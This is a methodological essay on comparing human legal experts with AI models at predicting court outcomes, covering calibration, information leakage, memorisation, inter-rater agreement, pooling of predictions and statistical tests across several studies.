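A predictor is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 60% confidence are correct about 60% of the time. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a predictor is from this. Researchers group the predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions.

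| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 20 |
| 95% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 20 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20, or 10 points. This predictor is overconfident whenever it states more than 60% confidence. A low error doesn't imply skill, though, because someone who flips a coin for every case and always states 50% confidence will have an error close to zero.

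In the class action study, the experts' calibration error was 17.5 and Longformer's was 5.14. Temperature scaling reduced Longformer's error to 2.34. This adjustment divides a model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using cases with known outcomes, before converting them to probabilities. It raises or lowers the model's confidence in its answers without changing them. A similar adjustment works for newer systems. *Calibrated Trust* found that one way of combining a language model's output with other evidence ruined its calibration on cases from the Strasbourg court, and that adjusting a single parameter restored it.

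Comparing 17.5 with 2.34 is unfair to the experts, because nobody adjusted their ratings. Researchers could have adjusted them in much the same way, for example by reading every 4 or 5 as "60% sure" if such answers had turned out to be right 60% of the time. The fairer comparison is between 17.5 and 5.14, both measured before any adjustment.

Even the 17.5 is hard to interpret, since Semo and colleagues don't explain how they converted ratings into probabilities. Suppose an expert rates every answer 1 and gets half of them right. The calibration error is zero if a rating of 1 means 50%, the lowest sensible confidence when there are two possible answers, but 30 points if it means 20%. Some of the experts' apparent overconfidence or underconfidence may therefore come from the conversion. The tribunal study's tick-box recorded less, but it had a defined meaning. Asking experts for a percentage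 would have avoided both problems.

The students in the Liverpool study by Mumford and colleagues rated their confidence in a survey at the end. The more confident students did slightly better at predicting Strasbourg judgments, but the correlation was only 0.22 and, with 41 students, not statistically significant.

### Training and practice cases

Predictors can learn what a label means from written instructions, but practice cases with known outcomes can also show them how the court tends to decide. The Liverpool students started with two hours of training, which included practice cases without verdicts. They then predicted cases for four hours, spent an hour on eight practice cases with verdicts, and predicted for four more hours. The researchers wanted to copy how people test language models, first with no solved examples and then with a few.

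The students' average MCC rose from 0.039 before they saw the eight solved cases to 0.130 afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant, but both scores are close to zero, which is what guessing would produce, and accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.1%. The solved cases may have helped, or the students may simply have improved with four hours' practice, as Mumford and colleagues acknowledge. A control group that kept practising without seeing the verdicts would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

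The individual scores also look very noisy. Students' scores in the first half had almost no correlation with their scores in the second (0.033). If the test measured a stable skill, students who did better in the first half should have tended to do better in the second.

About half the students also received a structured outline of how the court reasons about the right to a fair trial, and took two tests on it. They worked faster, averaging 99 predictions compared with 77 for the others, but their predictions were not significantly better. Higher test scores were not associated with better predictions either. Knowing the legal framework and predicting how the court applied it seem to be fairly separate abilities, at least among students.

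Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, concede that the training may have been insufficient because it lacked worked examples led by an expert. They contrast it with another of their studies, in which 27 law students marked which legal factors were present in a judgment. Those students practised alone and in groups and discussed the results with the organisers, one of whom had legal expertise. They agreed with one another about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% in the prediction study. Better training may partly explain the difference, but the students also had an easier task because they read the part of the judgment where the court explains its reasoning.

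Telling the experts the base rate would be a simpler form of training. A Liverpool student who knew that 60% of the cases had ended in a violation could have answered "violation" every time and beaten the group's accuracy of 51%. A fine-tuned model picks up the base rate from its training cases, so a study that compares accuracy should give the experts the base rate too. In the tribunal study, T5 learned from thousands of labelled cases, while the experts' instructions contain no solved cases or base rates.

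How much preparation experts should get depends on how their score will be used. Two hours may be enough to measure how law students perform on an unfamiliar task. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. It therefore recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the topics and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short literature review before they saw the full task. None of the legal studies described here gave its experts nearly as much preparation.

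## What the experts may see and look up

Five legal experts in India matched the Supreme Court's decisions 94% of the time. In Brazil, 22 judges and court clerks who predicted appeals did only slightly better than chance. The two groups read very different documents. *ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) gave the Indian experts the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, except the closing part that announced the decision. *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (De Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) gave the Brazilian experts only the lower court's ruling that was under appeal. Experience is unlikely to explain the gap, because the Indian experts were a law professor and students, while the Brazilians had worked in federal courts for 11 years on average.

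The table sets these two studies beside the US class action study and the Liverpool study of Strasbourg judgments.

| | India | Brazil | US class actions | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Malik and colleagues | de Menezes-Neto and Clementino | Semo and colleagues | Mumford and colleagues |
| Court | Supreme Court of India | Appeal panels for federal small claims | US courts | European Court of Human Rights |
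| Experts | Law professor and students (5 people) | 5 federal judges, 17 clerks | Legal experts at a company, final-year law students | 41 final-year students, 11 of them in computer science |
| Input | Judgment without its ending | Ruling under appeal | Facts and allegations in the complaint | Facts section of the judgment |
| Aids and limits | Worked alone | Ruling only | No outside information about the case | Eight solved cases halfway; an outline of the law for about half |
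| Experts' result | 94% accuracy | MCC 0.125 | 53% accuracy | About 50% accuracy |
| Best model | 78% accuracy | MCC 0.369 | 63% accuracy | None tested |
| Experts' MCC | About 0.88 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The last row puts the experts on the same scale. The Indian figure is estimated from their accuracy and the nearly even split of outcomes, and the US figure is calculated from the published precision and recall. The Indian experts are close to perfect, while the other three groups are close to guessing.

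### With and without the court's reasoning

The Indian experts predicted 56 outcomes and marked the sentences that explained each one. They gave the top rank to sentences that led immediately to the decision, so the text they read could include the last steps of the court's argument. The models relied on the same passages. BERT did best, at 67% accuracy, when given only the last 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each judgment. On other selections of the text, it scored between 58% and 64%.

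The experts made 17 errors in 280 predictions, and three confusing judgments account for 8 of them. In one of these, the court had already accepted an appeal, and the losing side asked it to review that decision. The court explained why its first decision was right, which meant rejecting the new request, but two experts thought it was accepting the appeal. They misread a text that contained the answer, rather than misjudging what a court would do. The experts' 94% accuracy therefore measures something closer to identifying outcomes than to forecasting them.

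Malik and colleagues defend the long input by arguing that judges weigh the lower court's ruling, the arguments, the statutes and the precedents as well as the facts. That is a good reason to include all of those, since a lawyer could know them before the decision, but it doesn't justify including the court's reasoning, which nobody outside the court can read until the case is over. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) uses the same collection of judgments but gives models only the facts, statutes and precedents. Researchers still use the 56 judgments to test new systems, including the one in *Vichara* (2026), so readers can easily mistake the 94% for a measure of how well lawyers predict.

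The 16-point gap between the Indian experts and the best model is also approximate, because the model's 78% comes from all 1,517 test judgments and the experts read only 56 of them.

In Brazil, the ruling under appeal could not reveal the appeal's outcome, because it was written before the appeal panel decided. But it also lacked much of what the panel would consider. The panel reads the losing side's arguments and the other side's reply, which neither the experts nor the models saw. A judge who reads only a sound-looking ruling can't tell whether the appellant has found a flaw in it. Panels affirm 79% of rulings, so the experts had to pick out a fairly small group of reversals without seeing either side's arguments on appeal.

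Semo and colleagues say the Brazilian experts read the entire case description, and conclude that their own experts had a much harder task. But De Menezes-Neto and Clementino state that the Brazilian experts were given only the first ruling. The two tasks were therefore more alike than Semo and colleagues suggest, since both groups worked from one early document. Both groups also did poorly.

In the class action study, the experts read the complaint, which gives only the plaintiff's side. The researchers had removed the introduction, which contained details about the judge, and background about the parties. The experts could read all the remaining text. Longformer scored higher than they did, even though it processed only the first 2,048 tokens of texts that averaged almost 2,700. Of the 200 cases, 108 were wins, so answering "win" every time would have scored 54%, just above the experts.

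More text did not always help the models either. Those that read only the allegations, cut to 512 tokens, scored about 65% to 67%, compared with about 63% for those that read up to 2,048 tokens of facts and allegations. The facts came first and were often repetitive, so they used up much of the space. An equal-information test should therefore record how much of the text the model processed, as well as what the researchers gave it.

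The Liverpool study comes closest to a controlled test of how the input affects predictions, because the same students predicted the same cases twice. They first read the circumstances of the case and chose "violation" or "no violation". Then they read the section on the relevant law and chose again. Their combined accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.3%, and their average MCC from 0.068 to 0.093. Neither change was large, and the difference was not statistically significant.

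Legal background made little difference. Law students who had studied the human rights court or worked on its cases averaged 47.5%, computer science students 48.1% and the other law students 53.2%. These scores show that the students could not work out the outcomes from the facts. Mumford and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they conclude that descriptions of the facts are not enough to classify outcomes accurately. A practitioner before the Strasbourg court might have seen more in the same facts, as the researchers partly concede. The two UK tribunal experts also had only facts and claims, in about 120 words, and reached 69% with four labels to choose from.

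The tribunal result is a reason for caution about the whole comparison. The four studies in the table differ in court, type of dispute, base rate and expertise as well as in input. The ranking fits but doesn't prove the idea that experts do well when they can read the court's reasoning and badly when they can't. A direct test would compare two similar groups of lawyers, one given a set of judgments with the reasoning and the other given the same judgments without it. None of the four studies did this.

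The input may also affect whether the experts or the model predict better. The Indian experts were far better at following a court's argument through several pages than the models of 2021, many of which could take in only 512 tokens at a time. The Brazilian model had little reasoning about the appeal to follow, but it could learn from 612,961 earlier appeals which kinds of ruling tend to be overturned. An expert's lead on a text full of reasoning is therefore weak evidence about whether experts or models would predict better from a complaint.

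### Clues in facts written afterwards

Taking out the reasoning does not remove all the leakage, because the court may have written its account of the facts to support the decision. Semo and colleagues add that a predictor who reads that account also benefits from the court's work in deciding which facts mattered.

The summary in the lift engineer's case shows how this can happen. It states as a fact that he freed the passengers without a barrier. It then describes how his employer suspended him, investigated, considered his side, found three allegations proved, and had a second manager hear his appeal. In an unfair dismissal claim, the tribunal decides whether the employer acted reasonably, and the summary reads like a description of one who did. These steps may all have taken place, and if so they are legitimate evidence. But the summary omits the engineer's own account of them, which might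 have disputed their fairness. An expert who predicts "claimant loses" could be applying employment law or picking up the judge's view of the case, and the score doesn't show which.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that emotionally loaded words in a judge's account could hint at the outcome, and that both the legal experts and the models may have picked up on them. Both read the same summaries, but they may not have gained equally from these hints. A fine-tuned model is trained on thousands of summaries with their outcomes and can learn that a certain phrase usually goes with a loss, whereas an expert who is shown no solved cases has to notice the phrase and guess what it suggests about the outcome.

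Researchers can try to mask clues to the outcome. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which tests models on decisions from court registries in several countries, removes the names of the outcome labels from the text. The paper notes that structural cues remain, such as the way a court arranges a certain kind of decision. Masking therefore only limits how much of a model's success can come from copying a label.

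The other approach is to use material from before the decision. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) does this on a large scale, forecasting pending civil lawsuits from the court record. Scores on early documents can be lower because the documents lack clues to the outcome or because they lack facts, as Watson and colleagues also note. Having lawyers predict from both versions would help separate these causes. If the lawyers said the early version lacked a filing date or a piece of evidence, researchers would know at least part of the drop came from missing facts.

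### Bans on looking up the case

Most of these cases are public, so an expert can find the outcome online in a minute. Xie and colleagues told their tribunal experts not to search for the case but allowed general legal sources, such as textbooks and databases, provided that these did not discuss it. Semo and colleagues were stricter and wanted answers based only on the text on the screen. They say they made sure nobody looked for news reports or checked other legal platforms.

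These rules are part of equal information, which requires experts and models to work from the same material with the same permitted aids. The tribunal rule did not quite meet that standard. An expert unsure how tribunals treat a dismissal during pregnancy could look it up, but the models had no search tool, so GPT-4 had to rely on what it had learned in training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a search tool might have improved the models' scores. But GPT-4's training had presumably included a great deal of employment law, so it is unclear whether the experts or the model had access to better legal information.

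The tribunal spreadsheet also gave the experts each case's identifier, which contains a year. The law changed between 2011 and 2023, so knowing roughly when a claim began could help an expert apply the right version. The models received the facts and claims, without a separate field for the identifier. Removing the identifier from the spreadsheet or adding the year to the prompt would have been simple. Removing it would also have made the search ban harder to break, though the summaries still named many of the people and companies involved.

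A ban on searching relies on the experts' honesty, but they are able to comply with it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses an equivalent instruction for models. Its prompt asks for a prediction of a US Supreme Court justice's answer and forbids using information from the actual opinion or outcome. But a model may have learned the outcome in training, and nobody can tell from a one-letter answer whether it used that knowledge.

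### Outcomes the model may already know

Memorisation can reverse a comparison between a model and experts. Suppose a model has memorised the outcomes of 20 out of 100 test cases and predicts 60% of the other 80 correctly. It gets 20 + 48 cases right, or 68%. Experts who score 65% on the same cases appear to be 3 points behind, although they are 5 points better than the model at predicting cases it hasn't memorised.

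There is good evidence that language models have memorised some court cases. Early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found this, especially for widely discussed cases. The paper therefore examines 30 recent Strasbourg judgments on freedom of expression, though the researchers expected this to reduce memorisation, not eliminate it.

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), researchers asked a model to predict the result of a US Social Security appeal, Hargress v. SSA, as of a date before the ruling. The model gave a probability of 0.00, which matched the outcome, but it relied on sources from two weeks after that date. When the researchers blocked the later court records, the probability rose to 0.15. A yes-or-no test would have marked both answers the same way, so in this case memory mainly made the model look more certain than the earlier evidence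 justified.

Recall can also mislead a model. In a similar test in *TEMPO* (2026), a model predicting the disability claim in Luther v. Berryhill cited six pieces of evidence, three of which dated from after the cut-off. The later rulings it cited went against the claimant, but the recorded outcome was a win for her. A model that partly recalls a case, or invents a ruling, can get a prediction wrong that it might have got right from the facts.

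The broader tests suggest that such cases are not typical. *All Leaks Count* found less leakage in legal prediction, on average, than in the other kinds of forecasting it examined, because most legal predictions rested on precedents and procedural history from years earlier. *Multi-Legal-Bench* found no sign that models were more accurate on decisions they could have seen in training than on later ones. This limits the likely effect of memorisation but does not rule it out, because only two of the models had published training cut-offs early enough to guarantee that every decision from 2025 was new to them.

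*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) helps explain how models can know a lot of case law without depending on it. It uses CaseHOLD, a test in which a model reads a passage from a US opinion and picks the holding (the legal rule a case stands for) of a case the passage cites. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74.4% of the time, so it must have known many of the cases. Yet replacing every case name and citation in the full passages with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they could mostly answer from the passage. This result may not carry over to predicting outcomes, because a model might remember who won a famous case without reasoning about it. A test of outcome prediction should also check how much accuracy falls when the names are changed.

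The tribunal study did not run that check, and many real names remained in its summaries. Memorisation can't explain the experts' lead, because it would only have helped the models. If GPT-4 had remembered one outcome in ten, it would have needed only 49% on the rest to reach its overall 54%. The experts' real advantage would then have been larger than published.

Fine-tuned models can also learn about test cases from related judgments in their training data. If judgments from one employment dispute were split between the training and test sets, T5 could have been trained on the liability ruling and tested on the compensation ruling. Keeping all judgments from a dispute in the same set would prevent this.

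De Menezes-Neto and Clementino sorted their appeals by date, training their models on those decided up to March 2018 and using later ones for validation and testing. They call random splitting a critical flaw, because similar cases decided around the same time are more likely to end the same way. Malik and colleagues mixed judgments from 1947 to 2020 because they wanted a system that would work for any period. That suits a study of general patterns in judgments but simulates forecasting poorly, since a later judgment in the training set could discuss an earlier one in the test set and reveal how it ended.

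Even the Brazilian split did not keep the test period entirely out of training. Before training on outcomes, the researchers adapted their best model to legal language with all 3.1 million first rulings, including those from the test years. The model was not trained on the results of the test appeals. The experts also knew how the courts had developed by the time they took part, so a strict date limit would have been hard to impose on the model or the experts.

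### Physicians without search or colleagues

A ban on looking things up keeps experts from finding the answer, but it can also take away the tools they use at work. The legal studies offer little evidence of how much this matters. A more extreme example comes from a Microsoft study in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with AI systems on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

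Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or model then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A program held the full case file and revealed only what they requested. The physicians were 21 generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
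|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors who debate each step. The physicians' score covers the 56 newest cases and the models' scores cover all 304, but the AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so this difference does not inflate their lead. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training cut-offs, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' performance on them.

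The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. Nori and colleagues explain that the original cases are online, so a search could turn up the diagnosis, and that some search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the human score would partly reflect a model's ability. Both reasons are sound, but as the researchers acknowledge, physicians at work can check guidelines, open a textbook, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The generalists in the study had none of this help, while the models they were compared with had been trained on much of the medical literature. The AI panel also had simulated colleagues, though they added little accuracy because o3 alone already scored 78.6%.

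It is unclear how much of the gap the missing tools explain. Some of the models' advantage may have come from ordering more tests, since o3 spent more than twice as much as the physicians. But the budget version of MAI-DxO spent less than the physicians and was right four times as often. The best physician reached 41%, below GPT-4o. Search alone probably would not have closed a gap of nearly 60 points, but search combined with the right specialists might have closed a good part of it. Nori and colleagues did not test either condition. Their result supports the claim that these systems beat unaided generalists on rare and difficult cases, but it doesn't show that they beat doctors working as they normally do in hospitals.

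Lawyers face a similar problem. A solicitor assessing a claim would normally look for comparable decisions, and might ask a colleague how the local tribunal treats such claims. Mumford and colleagues suggest that predictions would improve with explicit references to leading cases and to when events took place. The students in their study had to work largely without either. A low score may therefore reflect the missing information as much as a lack of legal skill.

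The tribunal study's rule is a better compromise than Microsoft's ban, since it allowed general legal sources and excluded only those about the case itself. A closed library of statutes, textbooks and decisions from before the case would be safer still, and the model could search it too. Researchers could then have the experts predict each case once from the summary alone and again after using the library. The difference between the two scores would show how much the library helps, and the second score would be the fairer comparison for a model with search.

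## How many experts, how independent, and how certain the score is

The expert score comes from two people in the UK tribunal study, 22 in the Brazilian study and 41 in the Liverpool study. A bigger group is usually better, but 22 people can provide less information than expected if they think alike or each see only a handful of cases.

### Recruiting the experts

None of these studies drew a random sample of lawyers. The researchers used people they could reach.

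De Menezes-Neto and Clementino called judges individually and invited them and their clerks to take part. They approached people they knew had experience of the small claims courts, accepted everyone who was interested, and let each person predict as many appeals as they liked. Clementino is affiliated with a federal court in the same region, which presumably helped with recruitment. The resulting group was by far the most experienced in the legal studies. But judges who accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't, and a judge and clerks who work together every day probably share habits of thought.

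Semo and colleagues used employees of their own company and final-year law students as their experts, but don't state how many took part. They suggest that the experts did badly because lawyers specialise in narrow areas, while the class actions covered many. If so, the 53% partly reflects which lawyer got which case, and a securities lawyer might have done much better on securities cases.

The Liverpool students were paid for eight hours' work. Mumford and colleagues admit that some dropped out late and that the study's timing may have made the group unrepresentative even of students. The two tribunal experts were specialists in the right subject, but Xie and colleagues don't say how they found them or whether they paid them.

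| | UK tribunal | Brazil | US class actions | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | PhD candidates in employment law | Judges and clerks | Company employees, law students | Final-year students |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Personal calls | Own staff; not stated for students | Paid volunteers from three student groups |
| People | 2 | 22 | Not stated | 41 |
| Cases per person | 1,371 | 5 to 56 | Not stated | About 44 |
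| People per case | 2 | 1 | Not stated | Several, for at least some cases |

### Two people on every case, or 22 people on different ones

Radiologists have studied this choice in detail because they often test new equipment by having several doctors read the same scans. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes the factorial design, in which every reader evaluates every case, as the most common design and the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases.

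In the tribunal study, both experts predicted all 1,371 cases, so any difference in their scores can't be due to one having easier cases. Researchers can also measure how often the two agreed and find the cases that both got wrong. But each expert accounts for half of the score, and nobody could tell from the data whether either was unusually good or bad.

In the Brazilian study, each of the 690 appeals went to only one person. If a judge got 20 of 30 appeals right and a clerk got 15 of 30, the judge might be the better predictor or might have had easier appeals, and there is no way to tell which. It is also impossible to measure how often participants agree. The advantage of this design is that the score averages over 22 people, none of whom supplied more than 56 of the 690 answers (8%).

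But because participants chose how many appeals to predict, the person who predicted 56 counts eleven times as much in the group's score as the person who predicted five. In Liverpool, where everyone had the same number of hours, students who got through more cases predicted better (a correlation of 0.67). If a similar pattern held in Brazil, the participants who predicted the most appeals raised the group's score.

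A study can also fall between these two designs. The tribunal experts made 2,742 predictions. For about the same effort, 13 lawyers could each have predicted the same 210 cases. The score would have been a less precise estimate of performance on tribunal cases in general, but the predictions would have shown how much employment lawyers differ in their predictions, which is impossible to learn from two lawyers.

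### Why the experts work apart

Xie and colleagues told their two experts not to discuss the cases. If a junior lawyer sees a senior colleague's answer and defers to it, the two will agree, but the study will have only one independent opinion.

Discussion between experts could improve their predictions. One lawyer might point out a missed deadline that the other overlooked. But the resulting score would describe a team and should not be reported as the score of a typical lawyer. Researchers who want both scores can collect separate answers first, let the experts talk, and then collect a second set.

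Discussing what the labels mean compromises experts' independence less than discussing the cases. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people separately judged 120 conversations between AI agents and users, partly on whether the agent had complied with a written policy. They found it hard to agree on compliance, so they met once and decided that an agent complied if the final result did, even if it had corrected mistakes along the way. They then judged the conversations again separately, and both answered "compliant" more often. This raised the agreement expected by chance, so part of any rise in raw agreement after such a meeting would come from both people using one answer more often.

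A supervisor answered the tribunal experts' questions while they worked. Telling them whether a withdrawn claim counts as a loss is harmless, but telling them how tribunals usually treat late claims gives both experts the same opinion on a matter they were supposed to judge separately.

Even experts who never speak to each other may make the same mistakes. Two specialists in employment law have probably read the same textbooks and leading cases. If those textbooks focus on claims that reached a full hearing, both specialists may underestimate how many claims fail because they missed a deadline. Recruiting people with different backgrounds, such as a solicitor who acts for employers, a trade union adviser and a former tribunal judge, would help more than keeping the experts apart.

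### Cohen's kappa

Two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers each predict the same 100 cases.

| | Lawyer B: "wins" | Lawyer B: "loses" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: "wins" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lawyer A: "loses" | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

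They agree on 40 + 30 cases, or 70%. Lawyer A answers "wins" 50% of the time and lawyer B 60% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "wins" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases and both say "loses" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The same raw agreement can mean much less when one answer dominates. If two lawyers each answer "loses" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of zero.

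The tribunal experts' kappa was 0.421, which Xie and colleagues call moderate. They don't publish the raw agreement, but it can be estimated from how often the experts used each label. If the two experts used each label at similar rates, chance agreement was around 40%, and a kappa of 0.421 means they gave the same answer in about 65% of cases after reading the same 120 words.

A high kappa would not have made them right, since two lawyers who share a mistaken view of the law will agree very well.

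### The kappas for each label

Xie and colleagues also give a kappa for each label: 0.322 for "claimant wins", 0.191 for "claimant loses", 0.284 for "claimant partly wins" and 0.470 for "other". Taken at face value, these suggest that the experts disagreed most about losses, which would be odd because they predicted losses best.

The usual way to calculate a kappa for one label is to merge all the others, so that every answer becomes, say, "loses" or "not loses". The published values can't be kappas of this kind. *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average* (Warrens, 2011) shows that the overall kappa is always a weighted average of the one-label kappas. A label's weight depends on how many disagreements would involve it if the experts' answers were unrelated. Each disagreement counts towards two labels, such as "wins" from one expert and "loses" from the other, so no label can carry more than half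 the total weight, even if it is involved in every disagreement.

The highest average these four values allow is therefore 0.396, with half the weight on 0.470 and half on 0.322. This is below the published 0.421. The real weights would give a much lower average, because the experts hardly ever used "other". With weights estimated from their use of the labels, the average is about 0.26.

The paper doesn't explain how the four values were calculated. Each is probably a separate kappa for the cases in which the tribunal reached a particular decision, though this is an inference. Among the 618 cases that claimants lost, the experts answered "loses" about 81% of the time, so they would agree on that answer by chance in about 66% of those cases (0.81 × 0.81). That leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, which is what kappa measures. This would explain why the label the experts predicted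 best has the lowest value. It would also mean that the 0.470 for "other" is based on 11 cases.

### How far the two experts' errors overlapped

The estimate of 65% agreement also allows a rough check on whether the experts' mistakes were independent. With an average accuracy of 69.3%, the two experts together gave about 139 correct answers per 100 cases. They disagreed on about 35 of those cases, and at most one of them was right in each. So at least 104 of the correct answers came from cases where they agreed, which means both were right in at least 52 cases.

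Subtracting 52 from 139 gives at most 87 cases out of 100 in which at least one of the two experts was right, so both were wrong in at least 13. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 9 (30.7% of 30.7%).

Some of this overlap may come from shared training, but some must come from the cases themselves. If a summary leaves out the fact that decided the claim, both experts are likely to predict the wrong outcome, however different their backgrounds. The published scores don't show how much of the overlap comes from each cause.

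### Averages and majority votes

The tribunal study's 69.3% is the average of two people's scores, not the score of a pooled prediction. To score a pooled prediction, researchers first combine several experts' answers to each case into one answer, for example by majority vote, and then score that answer.

A majority vote can score much higher than the average expert. Suppose three experts each get 70% of cases right, there are two possible outcomes, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority vote therefore scores 78.4%, while the average of the three scores is 70%. Five such experts would reach 83.7% by majority vote.

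Shared mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose that in 20% of cases the summary is misleading and every expert gets it wrong, and that in the rest each expert is right 87.5% of the time. Each expert still scores 70% overall, but a majority vote of three scores 76.6%, and a vote of a thousand could not exceed 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent experts are each right 45% of the time, their majority vote is right only 42.5% of the time.

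Two experts can't form a majority when they disagree, so the tribunal study would have needed a third expert or a rule for breaking ties. Even if the tie-break always chose the right answer, the combined predictions would have scored at most about 87%, by the calculation above.

The Liverpool study's 51.1% accuracy is the share of all the students' answers that were correct, so students who did more cases count for more. The average of the students' individual scores was 50.4%. Neither figure is the accuracy of a pooled prediction, such as a vote, though readers could mistake the 51.1% for that.

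*TasteVal* takes a third approach and uses the best human attempt at each task. This makes sense for research tasks, where attempts vary in quality by degrees, but not when the only answers are "wins" and "loses". If one lawyer always said "wins" and another always said "loses", one of them would be right every time, so together they would get a perfect score. Using the lawyer with the best overall score is more reasonable, but the top scorer in a group has usually been somewhat lucky as well as skilled.

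A model's score can also depend on whether it is compared with one person or a group. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, four people and an automated grader labelled the same images. The grader's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, but its kappa with the majority of the four was 0.73, because the vote reduced the effect of individual quirks that no grader could match. That study used people's answers as the reference, so the effect doesn't carry over directly to court outcomes, but it shows how much a group's answer can differ from any member's.

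A fair comparison pools predictions on both sides or on neither. A single answer from a model should be compared with the average expert. If researchers let experts vote, they should also let the model answer several times, or let several models vote. Pooling also makes crowds of forecasters more accurate.

### How far chance could move the score

An expert score comes from a sample of cases, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a score p on n cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

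p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the score the experts would get on all such cases.

The class action experts scored 53% on 200 cases, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 200), or 6.9 points, and the interval runs from about 46% to 60%. They got 107 cases right, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 18% of the time, so the result doesn't support Semo and colleagues' conclusion that expert lawyers "perform better than chance".

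The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it for large samples. It becomes unreliable when there are few cases, as with the 45 class actions about which the experts felt confident. They got 60% of these right, and the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 45% to 73%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula on small test sets and recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones. It also notes that the formula doesn't fit F-scores, because an F-score is not a simple average over cases.

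The tribunal experts' accuracy is much more certain in this respect. With 1,371 cases, the margin of error is about 2.4 points, so the interval runs from roughly 67% to 72%, while T5's runs from about 60% to 65%. The choice of cases is therefore very unlikely to explain the experts' lead.

In Liverpool there were enough students to calculate an interval from how much their accuracies varied. The accuracies averaged 50.4% with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, which gives an interval of about 48% to 53% for the mean, well below the 60% base rate.

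Even so, the students had a faint sense of which cases were stronger. Their average MCC was 0.079, with a standard deviation of 0.078 across 41 people. This average is tiny but reliably above zero, at least for the cases they read. Their accuracy suggests a worse performance than their MCC does because they answered "violation" too rarely, badly underestimating how many applicants win. The published accuracy, MCC and base rate together imply that they gave that answer only about a third of the time.

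For Brazil, de Menezes-Neto and Clementino published a 99% interval for the experts' MCC. Its upper end is 0.226, well below the best model's 0.369. Their method treats the 690 answers as independent, but the answers came from 22 people. If some of those people were consistently better than others, the true interval is wider, though probably not wide enough to reach 0.369.

### Testing experts and models on the same cases

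To find out whether a model is more accurate than the experts, researchers should compare their answers case by case. They can use a paired test, such as McNemar's, to check whether the cases where one was right and the other wrong split more unevenly than chance would explain. The test leaves out the other cases because they don't show which is better.

In the class action study, Longformer got about 126 of 200 cases right (63%), and the experts got 107. How strongly this 19-case lead favors the model depends on how many cases both got right. The figures below are possible splits.

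| Only the model right | Only the experts right | Model's lead | Chance of a gap this large if they were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21 | 19 | About 2% |
| 59 | 40 | 19 | About 7% |

If the model's mistakes were unrelated to the experts' mistakes, the split would be close to the one in the second row. By the usual 5% standard, the difference would be significant in the first row but not in the second. Semo and colleagues write that their model "clearly outperforms" the experts, but they report no test, and the evidence may well be weaker than that claim implies.

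Researchers can use a power analysis to work out in advance how many cases they need. If the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, a study would need about 380 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point lead like this one. For a 5-point lead it would need around 1,500, somewhat more than the 1,371 in the tribunal study.

### Why two experts can't represent a profession

More cases make an expert score more precise, but only for the experts who took part. The tribunal study's interval of 67% to 72% describes how these two PhD candidates would do on other tribunal cases, not how other employment lawyers would do on the same ones.

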